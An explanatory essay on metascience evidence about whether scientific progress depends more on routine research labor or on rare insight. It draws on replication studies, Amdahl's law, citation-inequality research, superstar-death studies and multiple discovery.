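# How much of scientific progress comes from routine labor and how much from rare insight

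## What counts as routine labor in research, and what counts as insight?

Researchers and their staff spend most of their hours on tasks that someone has already specified, such as growing cells, running instruments, cleaning data and fixing software. Histories of science and prize committees mostly name the few people who had the ideas. Researchers in metascience, the empirical study of how scientists work and of who funds, staffs and credits them, have gathered evidence on what each kind of work adds to progress. Funders need to know whether to pay for more staff or look for people who choose better problems. Leaders in AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, now face the same question when they decide which tasks to hand to AI systems.

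Routine labor is research work whose goal and method are settled before it starts, so that a competent person can do it and another can check it. Execution is a broader term for carrying out a chosen experiment or analysis, which may be routine or take great skill. Research judgment, or "research taste", means choosing which problems to work on, designing experiments and interpreting their results. An insight is a new idea that changes what other researchers do. Every project needs some judgment, but most contain no insight in this sense. Because the definition depends on how other researchers respond, nobody can be certain at first that an idea is an insight.

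Writers on AI draw the line in much the same place. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI development, faster coding speeds up implementing experiments, while better taste improves which directions and experiments a project chooses and what it learns from them. The AI researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* also separate coding and debugging from forming hypotheses and analyzing results. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides judgment into how much a researcher learns from each experiment and how well she explores, and treats the number of experiments as a separate factor.

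### One project from question to paper

Suppose a laboratory is testing whether a compound slows tumor growth in mice. A principal investigator (PI) leads the group, secures its funding and sets its direction. A postdoctoral researcher, who has a doctorate and holds a temporary post, typically runs the project day to day. A graduate student does much of the bench work while training for a degree. Technical staff, whom the laboratory employs to run experiments or manage instruments, software or data, care for the animals and maintain the microscopes.

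Official statistics don't separate these roles. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to counting research personnel, sorts them into researchers, technicians and supporting staff, so a PI at her desk and a postdoc at the bench both count as researchers. Surveys of working time are slightly more informative. Professors surveyed in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) expected to spend about 20 hours a week on research, 7 on raising money and 24 on everything else. In physics, graduate students and postdocs spend 70–90% of their time on research, compared with roughly 30–60% for associate and full professors, according to *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024). The people who set a group's direction therefore contribute a modest share of its research hours, though neither source separates routine hours from thoughtful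 ones.

The later steps of a project are unusually well documented in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), which reports an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. A replication starts with the question already chosen and the method supposedly published, so it should be close to pure routine labor. The table lists the average durations beside the matching labels from NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, a standard list of 14 roles that publishers use to record who did what on a paper.

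| Step | CRediT role | Mean weeks (Errington and colleagues) | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Conceptualization | None: already chosen | Judgment |
| Design the experiment | Methodology | 30, then 19 for outside review of the plan | Judgment, with some routine calculation |
| Prepare cells, animals and materials | Resources | 12 | Routine |
| Run the experiment | Investigation | 90 | Routine until something fails, then skilled execution |
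| Analyze and write up | Formal analysis; writing | 24 | Routine statistics, judgment about meaning |
| Pass peer review | Writing (review and editing) | 22 | Judgment, and a good deal of waiting |

The role names record an activity but not how hard it was. "Investigation" covers both a technician who injects the fortieth mouse and whoever works out why the first thirty-nine gave no signal. A similar problem came up in one of the replications. The team planned to implant tumor cells that glow, wait until the glow reached a set level, and then give the drug, but the disease progressed and the glow never appeared. The team had to select the brightest cells and run a pilot study to find a new schedule before it could test the drug. In another case, the cells never took up enough of a required gene, and the team gave up after several attempts, a decision that also took judgment even though it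 came up during bench work.

None of the 193 published descriptions was complete enough for the team to write a full protocol without asking the original authors. Many of the missing details were clerical, such as catalog numbers or the density of cells in a dish, so that figure alone proves little about skill. Better evidence is that even with full protocols approved by outside experts, the team had to modify 67% of those it started, and managed to make all the needed changes in only 41% of these cases. Errington and colleagues point out that some of the trouble may have come from original findings that were wrong. Even so, a good part of what looks routine on paper seems to rest on know-how that nobody wrote down.

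Judgment about results is harder to notice because it looks like reading a number off a chart. One replication used different cell lines from the original study, though from the same type of cancer. Reviewers raised no objection when they saw the plan, but after the results failed to match the original, reviewers said the cell lines were a likely reason. The data could not settle which view was right, and the replicators declined to label their result "inconclusive".

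### Papers, citations and percentiles

Metascientists need a measure of progress to say how much any of this work contributes, and they mostly make do with publication data. The simplest measure is the number of papers, which gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. It also changes how scientists behave once their careers depend on it. *Scientific productivity*, a study of metrics and incentives, links rewards for large numbers of highly cited discoveries to a large share of papers whose results other laboratories cannot reproduce.

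Citations are meant to measure a paper's influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. Respondents rated 54% of 17,154 references as having had very minor or minor influence, which at most meant something like an added sentence in the discussion. References to highly cited papers were more likely to have had major influence, with the chance rising from about 6% for a paper with one citation to 16% for one with 1,000 and 21% for one with 10,000. Raw citation counts may therefore understate how much more influential the most cited papers are.

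Teplitskiy and colleagues also ran an experiment within the survey, showing some respondents how often a paper had been cited and hiding this from others. Seeing the count lowered the perceived quality of papers in the bottom half, so a paper's citation count partly creates its reputation, though it seems only to reflect it.

A citation percentile ranks a paper against others from the same field and year. This removes the advantage of older papers and of fields with long reference lists, but keeps every other fault of citation counts. Percentiles also cannot show whether a field advanced, because each field has a top 1% every year, including years when it made no progress.

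### Three meanings of "how much"

"How much of progress comes from routine labor?" can mean what share of research hours goes to routine work. Timesheets and surveys can answer that by showing who is busy, but they don't show what would happen if a laboratory hired someone.

How much routine labor contributes to progress depends on how much one more worker would add. A group may spend 90% of its hours on routine work and still gain almost nothing from a tenth technician, because the existing nine already finish everything the principal investigator can think of. In a group with many good, untested ideas, the same technician might add a lot. Measuring this gain requires comparing output with and without the extra person, which is much harder than counting hours.

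A third meaning is **what limits the pace**, or the bottleneck. This is the input whose shortage holds back output, so that adding more of everything else helps little. It may be neither labor nor insight. One of the cancer replications needed a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries a gene into cells, and the original laboratory had agreed to share it. More than a year later, the two institutions still hadn't signed a transfer agreement, so the replicators rebuilt the plasmid themselves. Review took another 41 of the average 197 weeks.

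### A project of 1,000 hours

The three meanings come apart clearly in a small example. A project takes 1,000 hours, of which 900 are routine and 100 go to judgment. Let *p* be the share of time that is routine, here 0.9, and let *s* be the factor by which someone speeds that part up. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A research project might take 900 hours of routine work and 100 hours of judgment. If the routine work goes ten times faster, it takes 90 hours, so the project takes 190 hours in total and runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if the routine work took no time, the 100 hours of judgment would remain, so the speedup could never exceed 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

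So far every project has counted the same. Now suppose that only 1 project in 10 yields a worthwhile result, and that choosing better problems raises this to 2 in 10. The number of worthwhile results doubles with no change in the hours worked.

| Speed of routine work | Hours per project | Speedup | Hours per success at 1 in 10 | Hours per success at 2 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
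| 2 times faster | 550 | 1.8 | 5,500 | 2,750 |
| 10 times faster | 190 | 5.3 | 1,900 | 950 |
| 100 times faster | 109 | 9.2 | 1,090 | 545 |
| Instant | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |

Starting from the top row, a tenfold gain in routine speed helps far more than doubling the success rate. After that gain, doubling the success rate helps more, because even making routine work instant would bring only a 1.9-fold improvement. Routine work's share of the hours has also fallen, to 90 of 190, or 47%. A figure such as "90% of research is routine" therefore describes a laboratory with particular tools, and it goes out of date when those tools improve.

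The result also depends heavily on *p*. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI-assisted hardware design, gives an example in which the accelerated step takes only 20% of the total time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and even an instant step would raise that only to 1.25. Those numbers are illustrative, as are the 900 and 100 hours used here.

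### When the formula fails

The calculation treats the 100 hours of judgment as fixed, but faster routine work produces more output for someone to check. If checking takes a senior person 50 extra hours, the project takes 240 hours and the speedup drops from 5.3 to 4.2. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models this human effort. In the model, people specify a task, divide it up, check the output and correct mistakes, and the effort for each grows in proportion to the size of the task. In his simulations, a more capable AI assistant cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the task still roughly doubled the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from his assumptions, so the simulations do not test it. Automatic tests or machine-checked proofs could make checking nearly effortless, but in the model this only lowers the effort per decision,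 because a person still has to specify whatever is new in the task.

The formula also assumes that the steps run one after another, but a PI can plan the next study while the mice grow. And it assumes that the project stays the same size. Liang cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. In the example, the laboratory could still spend 1,000 hours and do what used to be 9,000 hours of routine work in 900 of them. It would test far more compounds with the same 100 hours of thought.

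Most of all, the formula assumes that the two kinds of work cannot replace each other. The economist Benjamin Jones relaxes this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks and separates the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at them, and how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Amdahl's law corresponds to a harmonic mean, an average in which the small values dominate. Suppose we keep that average but let the laboratory move the hours it saves on routine work into judgment. If routine work becomes ten times faster, his equations give a speedup of about 6.8 instead of 5.3, with judgment rising from 10% to about 26% of the hours. The maximum possible speedup rises from 10 to 100. Moving the hours requires people who can do both kinds of work, and a group of one PI and nine technicians may not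 have them.

To judge which version is closer to real science, Jones cites his earlier estimates with Ahmadpoor, which cover hundreds of fields and put the typical field near the harmonic mean. Those estimates come from differences among the people on a team, so they are only indirect evidence about trading machine work against human judgment. Jones also notes that a computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not sped up by anything like that factor. Other models, such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), simply assume that research tasks are complements, meaning inputs that need one another.

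Cheap trials might still replace good choices if a laboratory could try nearly everything and keep what works. Drug companies have moved far in this direction. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, while screening each one became about ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

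Scannell and Bosley's explanation starts from the quality of the screening test. In their model, each candidate drug has a score on the test and a true value in patients, and the two are correlated. The company takes forward the candidates that score above a threshold, and the model calculates what fraction of these work. Over much of the range examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved that fraction more than screening ten times as many candidates did. Even a thousandfold increase in screening made very little difference when the test was poor, though it did help when the test was good. These results come from a simulation, and Scannell and Bosley's further claim that the industry's tests have become worse over time is a hypothesis. But the model implies that running many quick trials can replace judgment only when the test is good, for AI agents as much as for chemists. Ten quick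 projects with a 1 in 10 chance each will produce one success on average, and the laboratory gains from it only if its test can pick it out.

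## Do a few scientists produce most of the progress?

In the 1,000-hour example, every project had the same chance of success, whoever ran it. But real scientists differ enormously in how much they publish and how often others use their work. Metascientists have argued for about fifty years over whether the less prominent majority contributes much to progress.

The argument goes back to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who in *The Revolt of the Masses* credited much of the progress of experimental science to "the work of men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He thought this was possible because a good deal of physics and biology is "mechanical work of the mind", which almost anyone can do. Reliable methods let a scientist work in one small part of a subject and get results without really understanding what the methods are based on. The work he described is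 close to routine labor, though he meant the description as a complaint about specialists.

Metascientists turned the remark into the **Ortega hypothesis**, that progress depends on many modest contributions and that the great discoveries could not happen without them. The **Newton hypothesis** is that important work builds mainly on the important work of a few others. It is named after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. In 1976 Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin added the **Ecclesiastes hypothesis**, named after the biblical line that time and chance happen to everyone. On this view, scientists differ only a little in talent, and luck plays a large part in who makes the advances.

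Ortega would probably have rejected the hypothesis named after him. In *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) found no division between elite and ordinary scientists in his book. He put all modern scientists among the masses and wanted a cultivated minority to lead society. They also found that metascientists usually quote a version of the passage that leaves out the sentences about mechanical work without marking the omission. A remark about laboratory work thus became a different claim, about minor papers, which are much easier to count.

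### How uneven publication and citation are

According to Lotka's law, an old pattern in publication counts, the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the law implies that the 6% of authors with at least ten papers write about 45% of the total. The historian Derek Price went further and argued that the number of good scientists increases only slowly as science grows. People often state his idea as a square-root rule, under which quadrupling the number of scientists only doubles the number of good ones.

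The research blog Nintil reports a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of 15 million publishing scientists. Only 1% of them published every year from 1996 to 2011, but they had their names on 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Each of these papers may also have a dozen other authors, so the figures don't show who did the work.

Citations are at least as uneven. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) uses Google Scholar data from September 2026 to compare scientists within eight universities. At Princeton, the top 10% received 69% of the citations and the bottom half received less than 3%. These figures include only people with at least 500 citations and count only each person's citations above 500. Including everyone made the distribution at Princeton even more uneven.

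The elite's share varies from place to place. *Birth of prominent scientists* (Reyes Gonzalez, González Brambila and Veloso, 2018) found that among physicists in Mexico between 1984 and 2001, an elite of about 10% published 42% of the papers and received half the citations. The inequality is growing worldwide, according to *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of a study in *PNAS*.

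Frahm and Shepelyansky also looked at the papers of 15 Nobel laureates. On average, the most cited tenth of a laureate's papers drew 71% of that laureate's citations, and the bottom half drew 2.7%. Even the elite scientists that the Newton hypothesis is about mostly write papers that few others cite, and funding their best work means funding these papers too.

Figures like these are consistent with all three hypotheses. The many little-cited papers may be waste, or the famous ones may depend on them, and luck could produce much the same curve. To tell the hypotheses apart, metascientists look at what the important papers cite.

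### Cole and Cole on physicists

Jonathan and Stephen Cole, two American sociologists, tried this in physics. Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, concluded that later discoveries build on the work of a fairly small number of physicists. They took the most-cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up the people whose work it cited. Nintil, which quotes their article at length, gives the main results:

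- Nine leading departments had 21% of all physicists and received 60% of the references.
- Physicists with at least one award made up 26% of the profession and received 70%.
- Researchers with more than 60 citations of their own received 43%, against a base rate of 8%.

On average, a physicist in one of the nine departments received five to six times as many of these references as a physicist elsewhere. The 43% figure is weaker evidence. It is partly circular, because researchers with many citations are bound to appear often in reference lists. Measures based on departments and awards have less of this problem, or none.

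The Coles found that scientists who wrote papers of little importance also drew mostly on the elite. To check whether fame explained this, they compared physicists who had won a Nobel Prize by 1961 with those who would win one in the next few years. The future winners averaged 62 citations in 1961 and the past winners 42, so the prize itself had not created the future winners' citations.

They also found that 80% of the articles *Physical Review* published in 1963 had four citations or fewer in the 1966 *Science Citation Index*, and 47% had one or none. These figures attracted more attention. In *Shoddy research*, a column in *The Spectator*, Dixon (1972) wrote that many papers "have no influence whatever on the progress of science". But the 1966 index covers only one year. A paper that gains four citations every year has 40 after a decade, so it is not obscure.

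The Coles then asked whether physics could advance just as fast with far fewer physicists, and tentatively answered that it could. They acknowledged that 15–20% of the references in important papers were to scientists outside the elite, but argued that many other people could have done that work. Nintil gives an example in which three leading researchers cite papers by 30 of their 100 lesser-known colleagues, and nobody cites the other 70. If any competent physicist could have written the cited papers, the field needs about 30 such people instead of 100. The Coles compared these scientists to laboratory technicians, who do vital tasks that many other people could do.

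Under this reply, much of the Ortega hypothesis still holds. Modest work is necessary, and the only dispute is over how many people it takes. Settling that requires knowing what one more worker adds. Reference lists show whose work people used, but not what would have happened with fewer physicists or who would have been hard to replace. Those questions need other evidence, such as what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies.

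The proposal also requires departments to recognize promising students before they have done any research. The Coles believed departments could do this, though they worried that a smaller profession might deter some of the brightest applicants.

Stephen Cole later found evidence against his own inference. *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) followed new assistant professors in American physics departments from 1963 to 1975, a period when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The share with at least one citation in their first three years stayed roughly constant, though it should have fallen during the boom if departments had been hiring weaker physicists. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter, whereas Price had expected it to grow more slowly.

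One citation is a very low bar, and the result doesn't measure breakthroughs. Of the physicists hired from 1963 to 1965, 45% received no citations in 11 years, so by this measure many recruits contributed little. But when departments cut back, they seem to have lost the useful recruits along with the others. The 1972 proposal requires a way to tell the two groups apart when hiring, and physics departments apparently had not found one.

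### The papers of 2003

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*. They took research articles and conference papers from 2003 in 6,578 journals, and the earlier papers these cited. They counted each paper's citations over the five years after its publication and placed it in one of six percentile classes: the bottom half, 50th to 75th, 75th to 90th, 90th to 95th, 95th to 99th, and the top 1%.

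Because both the citing and the cited papers had a class, the hypotheses made different predictions:

- **Ortega:** highly cited papers and medium-cited papers refer equally often to work of medium impact, meaning the classes that begin at the 50th and 75th percentiles.
- **Newton:** highly cited papers refer to top 1% papers more often than medium-cited papers do.
- **Ecclesiastes:** the impact of a paper has no systematic relation to the impact of what it cites.

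This design avoids the circularity in the Coles' figure of 43% by comparing the reference lists of top papers with those of ordinary papers. Top papers are highly cited by definition, so it proves little that everybody cites them. The definition doesn't imply that their own reference lists will differ from those of ordinary papers.

Bornmann and colleagues found such a difference in all four fields. The top 1% of papers cited other top 1% papers more often than any other class of papers did, and the lower a paper's impact, the more of its references went to medium-impact work. The gaps were large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smaller still in the social sciences. Nintil reads the published graph as showing that more than half the references in top life sciences papers went to other top papers.

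| Field | Papers from 2003 | References analyzed | Share of all references that the database covered | Share going to top 1% papers, all citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | 3,809,845 | 43% | Over 20% |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | 2,373,799 | 31% | Over 20% |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | 3,317,683 | 31% | Under 20% |
| Social sciences | 41,095 | 278,146 | 3% | Under 10% |

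The social science result deserves little weight because the database covered only 3% of the references in those fields. Social scientists often publish in books, and their most important work may appear outside journals. Bornmann and colleagues also suggest that these fields split into schools of thought that pay little attention to one another, so no single set of papers dominates.

They then considered whether lazy authors were just citing whatever was already famous. To test this, they repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, and the pattern hardly changed. Researchers who published in 2003 had mostly written their papers by the end of 2002, so they couldn't have known which of these recent papers would become highly cited.

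This check makes it unlikely that the fame of the cited papers explains the result. But readers know from the first day who wrote a paper and which journal accepted it, so the fame of authors and journals could still play a part. Large research programs that cite their own work could also produce some of the pattern. Bornmann and colleagues could not remove self-citations because too many authors share a name. In 2009 alone, the database held 8,173 documents by people called Singh. A fast-growing specialty might have a similar effect, since its papers cite one another and all gain citations.

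Bornmann and colleagues suggest that funders might concentrate money on elite groups, especially in the life and health sciences, but their data only partly support this. Compared with other papers, top papers rely more on top work, but a notable share of their references still goes to medium-impact work. As Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether the leading researchers could have done their own work without it.

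### What reference lists leave out

Ortega wrote about experimental science, where much of the help never takes the form of a paper. Bornmann and colleagues concede that his claim covers technical support and other assistance that citations miss, whereas Newton was speaking as a theorist, who is more likely to have relied on published work. In the cancer replications, running the experiments took longer than any other step, and a reference list would show almost nothing about who did that work or how well. The tests so far examine whether minor papers matter, and they provide very little evidence about the routine labor inside the projects that produce major papers, which is often done by people who go unnamed.

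Reference lists are also incomplete records of what scientists read. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts pointed out in the 1980s that if a paper draws on ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only some of that chain. Nintil replies that with complete lists, citations might be even more unevenly distributed among papers. Biologists who use PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, rarely cite the original paper, and if they always did, an already famous paper would gain even more citations. That is plausible for methods with a well-known inventor, but Nintil presents it as an assumption that still needs testing.

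Some authors cite works they haven't read. Hoerman and Nowicke found evidence of this in the literature that debates the Ortega hypothesis. Seven articles reproduced the Coles' version of the quotation, and six of them repeated all three of its copying errors. One author gave the book's title as *The Revolution of the Masses*, and another pair of authors then made the same mistake in two articles. A shared error doesn't prove that someone skipped the book, and a single case can't show how common the habit is. Still, copying from other people's reference lists adds citations to works that already have them, which would make science look more dependent on a few scientists than it is.

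The Matthew effect, named by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the tendency for recognition to go to those who already have it. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues measured it by tracking citations to scientists' earlier papers after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave the scientists a prestigious appointment. The papers had not changed, so any extra citations had to come from status. Nintil puts the gain at about one citation per paper on average. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about three, and the effect faded over roughly ten years. In another study, Nobel laureates' citations per paper fell by about 11% after the prize, then recovered.

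These effects look too small to explain the gaps in the Princeton figures. But the scientists in both studies were already prominent, so the results don't show how many citations an equally good paper from an unknown laboratory would have failed to get. The survey experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues suggests that a low citation count by itself harms a paper's reputation.

### Tests that look for real influence

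More recent work mostly confirms that important papers draw on other important papers, but it weakens the case for funding only an elite. The dataset *PST-Bench* (2024) excludes references that made no difference by having annotators mark each paper's key sources. Most papers had only one. The top 20% of source papers inspired a little over 40% of the others, a far weaker concentration than in ordinary citation counts. Sampling may explain part of the difference. A paper that inspired fifty others will appear as a source only once if the dataset includes only one of the fifty, and most sources in *PST-Bench* do appear only once.

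*The backbone of science* (Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to try to identify the references that had supplied an idea or method a paper could not have done without. The model kept roughly 15–25% of references. In four of the five research areas studied, the remaining citations were slightly more concentrated than before, and the most-cited papers were largely the same. This appears to support the Newton hypothesis, but the continued concentration is weak evidence that the model found the true sources, because choosing the same number of references at random often produced a distribution that statistical tests could not distinguish from the model's. Two similar prompts also produced rather different selections, with an overlap of only about 30%.

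Jeong and colleagues found that highly cited papers were less likely to cite each other in the reduced network than in the full one, which counts somewhat against the Newton hypothesis. If the model's selection was accurate, some references between famous papers are only a formality, and Bornmann and colleagues would have counted them as influence. Jeong and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of percentile classes, so it is unknown how much excluding such references would change the result.

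Timing matters more for funding. In *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science*, Liu, Kunal and colleagues (2023) analyzed over 30 million papers published between 1970 and 2014. They counted how many citations each paper's references had when it was published and how many they eventually received. High-impact papers had references that were also highly cited in the long run, as the Newton hypothesis predicts. But among papers whose references ended up equally cited, those whose references had fewer citations at the time went on to have more impact.

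Liu and colleagues combine the two counts into what they call capacity:

capacity = 1 − (references' average citations when the new paper appears) / (references' average citations in the long run)

If a paper's references average 5 citations when it comes out and eventually average 100, its capacity is 0.95. About 15% of papers with a capacity of 0.9 or more ended up among the 5% most cited, compared with about 4% of those below 0.6. Nobel Prize-winning papers also had unusually high capacity.

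Some of this may run in the opposite direction, since a successful paper brings attention to the work it cites and so raises that work's long-run citation count in the formula. In 1955 the physicist John Goodenough published a theory of magnetism in certain metal oxides. The paper still had fewer than 15 citations in the mid-1990s, when new experimental techniques led several groups to take up the theory. Their papers became highly cited, and thousands of later papers have cited his. A funder choosing by citation counts in 1990 would have had no reason to notice Goodenough's paper.

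## Would the discoveries have been made without their discoverers?

John Goodenough's theory of magnetism has been cited thousands of times, but those citations can't show whether someone else would have worked it out during the forty years before other physicists took it up. If a rival had published it first, the rival's paper would have received the citations, and later papers might look much the same.

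To estimate how replaceable a discoverer is, metascientists study events that approximate what would have happened without that person. Sometimes a heart attack, an accident or a dismissal suddenly removes a scientist from a field, and how colleagues fare afterward helps to measure what that scientist added. At other times, several people make the same discovery independently. These simultaneous discoveries are better evidence about what limits the pace of science, because they suggest that something other than the lack of a particular person was holding the discovery back.

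### Collaborators of scientists who died suddenly

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) selected 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, based on funding, citations, patents and honors. Of these, 112 had died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated and prepared for.

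They then followed 5,267 of the stars' coauthors, all on the faculty of US medical schools and many of them heads of their own laboratories. They matched nearly every coauthor with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator had lived, and counted each person's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. Part of this decline came from losing the papers they would have written with the star. When joint papers were excluded, the decline was about 5%. It took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors' output did not recover.

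The average star had 47 such coauthors. If each lost 8.2% of their output, one star's death cost the equivalent of nearly four coauthors' entire output, even though most coauthors would hardly have noticed their own loss.

The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose own papers overlapped most with the star's topics, against 6–7% for the rest. Losses also seemed larger when the star was highly cited, though that result was only on the edge of statistical significance. It seems less likely that teams had lost a skill they needed for work in progress, because the average pair had last published together nine years before the death, and close or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the others. Coauthors also did not lose more when the star had ties to the panels that award federal grants, and working at the same institution made no clear difference.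 Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

They call their own case for this circumstantial. They studied only the deaths of star scientists, not those of ordinary scientists or of technicians who kept several laboratories' instruments running, so the study can't show that ideas are harder to replace than skilled labor. It also follows only coauthors, so it would miss anyone else who picked up the work.

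### Newcomers to a dead star's subject

To check for such people, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed research fields instead of coauthors in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. This time they studied 452 elite life scientists who died while still active, including those who died after a long illness.

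The study defines a subfield very narrowly. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, the economists collected the articles that PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, lists as related. A 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, from the biologist Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, had 72 related articles. The economists compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were alive. They excluded the star's own papers from each subfield's output, so a death could not lower that output just by removing the subfield's most productive author.

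After the star's death, papers by former coauthors fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6%. Because coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, total output still rose by about 5%, though that change could be due to chance.

The new papers were cited unusually often. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% of biomedical papers by citations, while the number of their papers in the bottom half hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research and on research from outside the subfield. They do not seem to have overturned the star's findings.

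Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Few of the stars could have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a federal grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a more highly cited star and about 4% after the death of a less cited one, which fits this explanation. But subfields differ in many ways besides the fame of their stars, and the economists treat these comparisons as correlations.

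A subfield can evidently lose its leading scientist and go on producing at least as many papers, including very influential ones. That is strong evidence against the idea that progress in a subject depends on one person. It is weaker evidence that anyone made the discoveries that scientist would have made, because the newcomers took the subject in a different direction. The newcomers also left other work to enter the subfield, and their total output did not rise, so science as a whole gained no papers. The largest increases came in subfields where the leading scientist had been losing momentum, and the last years of a career are a poor guide to what the same person contributed at the start.

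### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

Deaths usually remove one scientist at a time, whereas the Nazi government removed many at once by dismissing them from German universities. Allied bombing later destroyed many of the universities' buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the two events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities. Neither event depended on how well a department's research was going, so he could treat both as something close to an experiment.

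Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, or one fifth of the typical spread in output, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Losing scientists therefore reduced output about four times as much as losing the same percentage of facilities. These figures don't show which is better value for money, because a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings may cost different amounts. The ratio might also be different today in fields that depend on particle accelerators or other expensive equipment.

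The dismissal of star scientists did far more damage than other dismissals. Waldinger's explanation is that stars attract other successful scientists, so a department that lost one recruited less well for years. But the people it failed to recruit presumably worked elsewhere, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. A permanent loss to one German department could therefore be a much smaller loss to physics or chemistry.

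Waldinger's earlier study of the dismissals, *Peer effects in science* (2012), makes that reading more likely. He followed the scientists who stayed at German universities between 1925 and 1938 and found no evidence that losing local colleagues, even very good ones, made them less productive. The American coauthors' losses also depended on whether they shared the star's subject, while sharing a building had no clear effect.

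### Discoveries that several people made

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. If Bell had died the week before, we would still have the telephone. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives similar cases, including the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

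In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that once its preconditions are in place, an invention is inevitable and doesn't depend on any single inventor, though nobody can know it in advance. In 1961 Robert Merton found 261 examples and noted that several people had independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery itself.

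Merton still thought great scientists were important. He found that about 30 other scientists had, between them, also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. Each discovery would have happened without Kelvin, but it took a large group to do what he did alone. This is consistent with the Newton hypothesis, since a few people may do most of the important work even though others could have done each piece.

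The lists don't come from a complete survey of discoveries. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often it happens. A list of 261 multiples might come from 500 discoveries or from 50,000.

### A model based on chance

One way around this problem is to work out what the lists should look like if discoveries happened partly by luck. The historian Derek Price tried this in the early 1960s, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed it into a fuller model in the late 1970s. Suppose that *n* researchers work near a possible discovery, and that each has a small, independent chance *p* of making it in a given period. The average number of discoverers is then *m* = *np*, and the number who succeed follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events:

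P(*k* discoverers) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The table shows what the formula gives for 1,000 possible discoveries when *m* = 1, beside Price's tabulation of Merton's cases.

| Number of independent discoverers | Expected out of 1,000 possible discoveries | Cases on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Not listed |
| 1 | 368 | Not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
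| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

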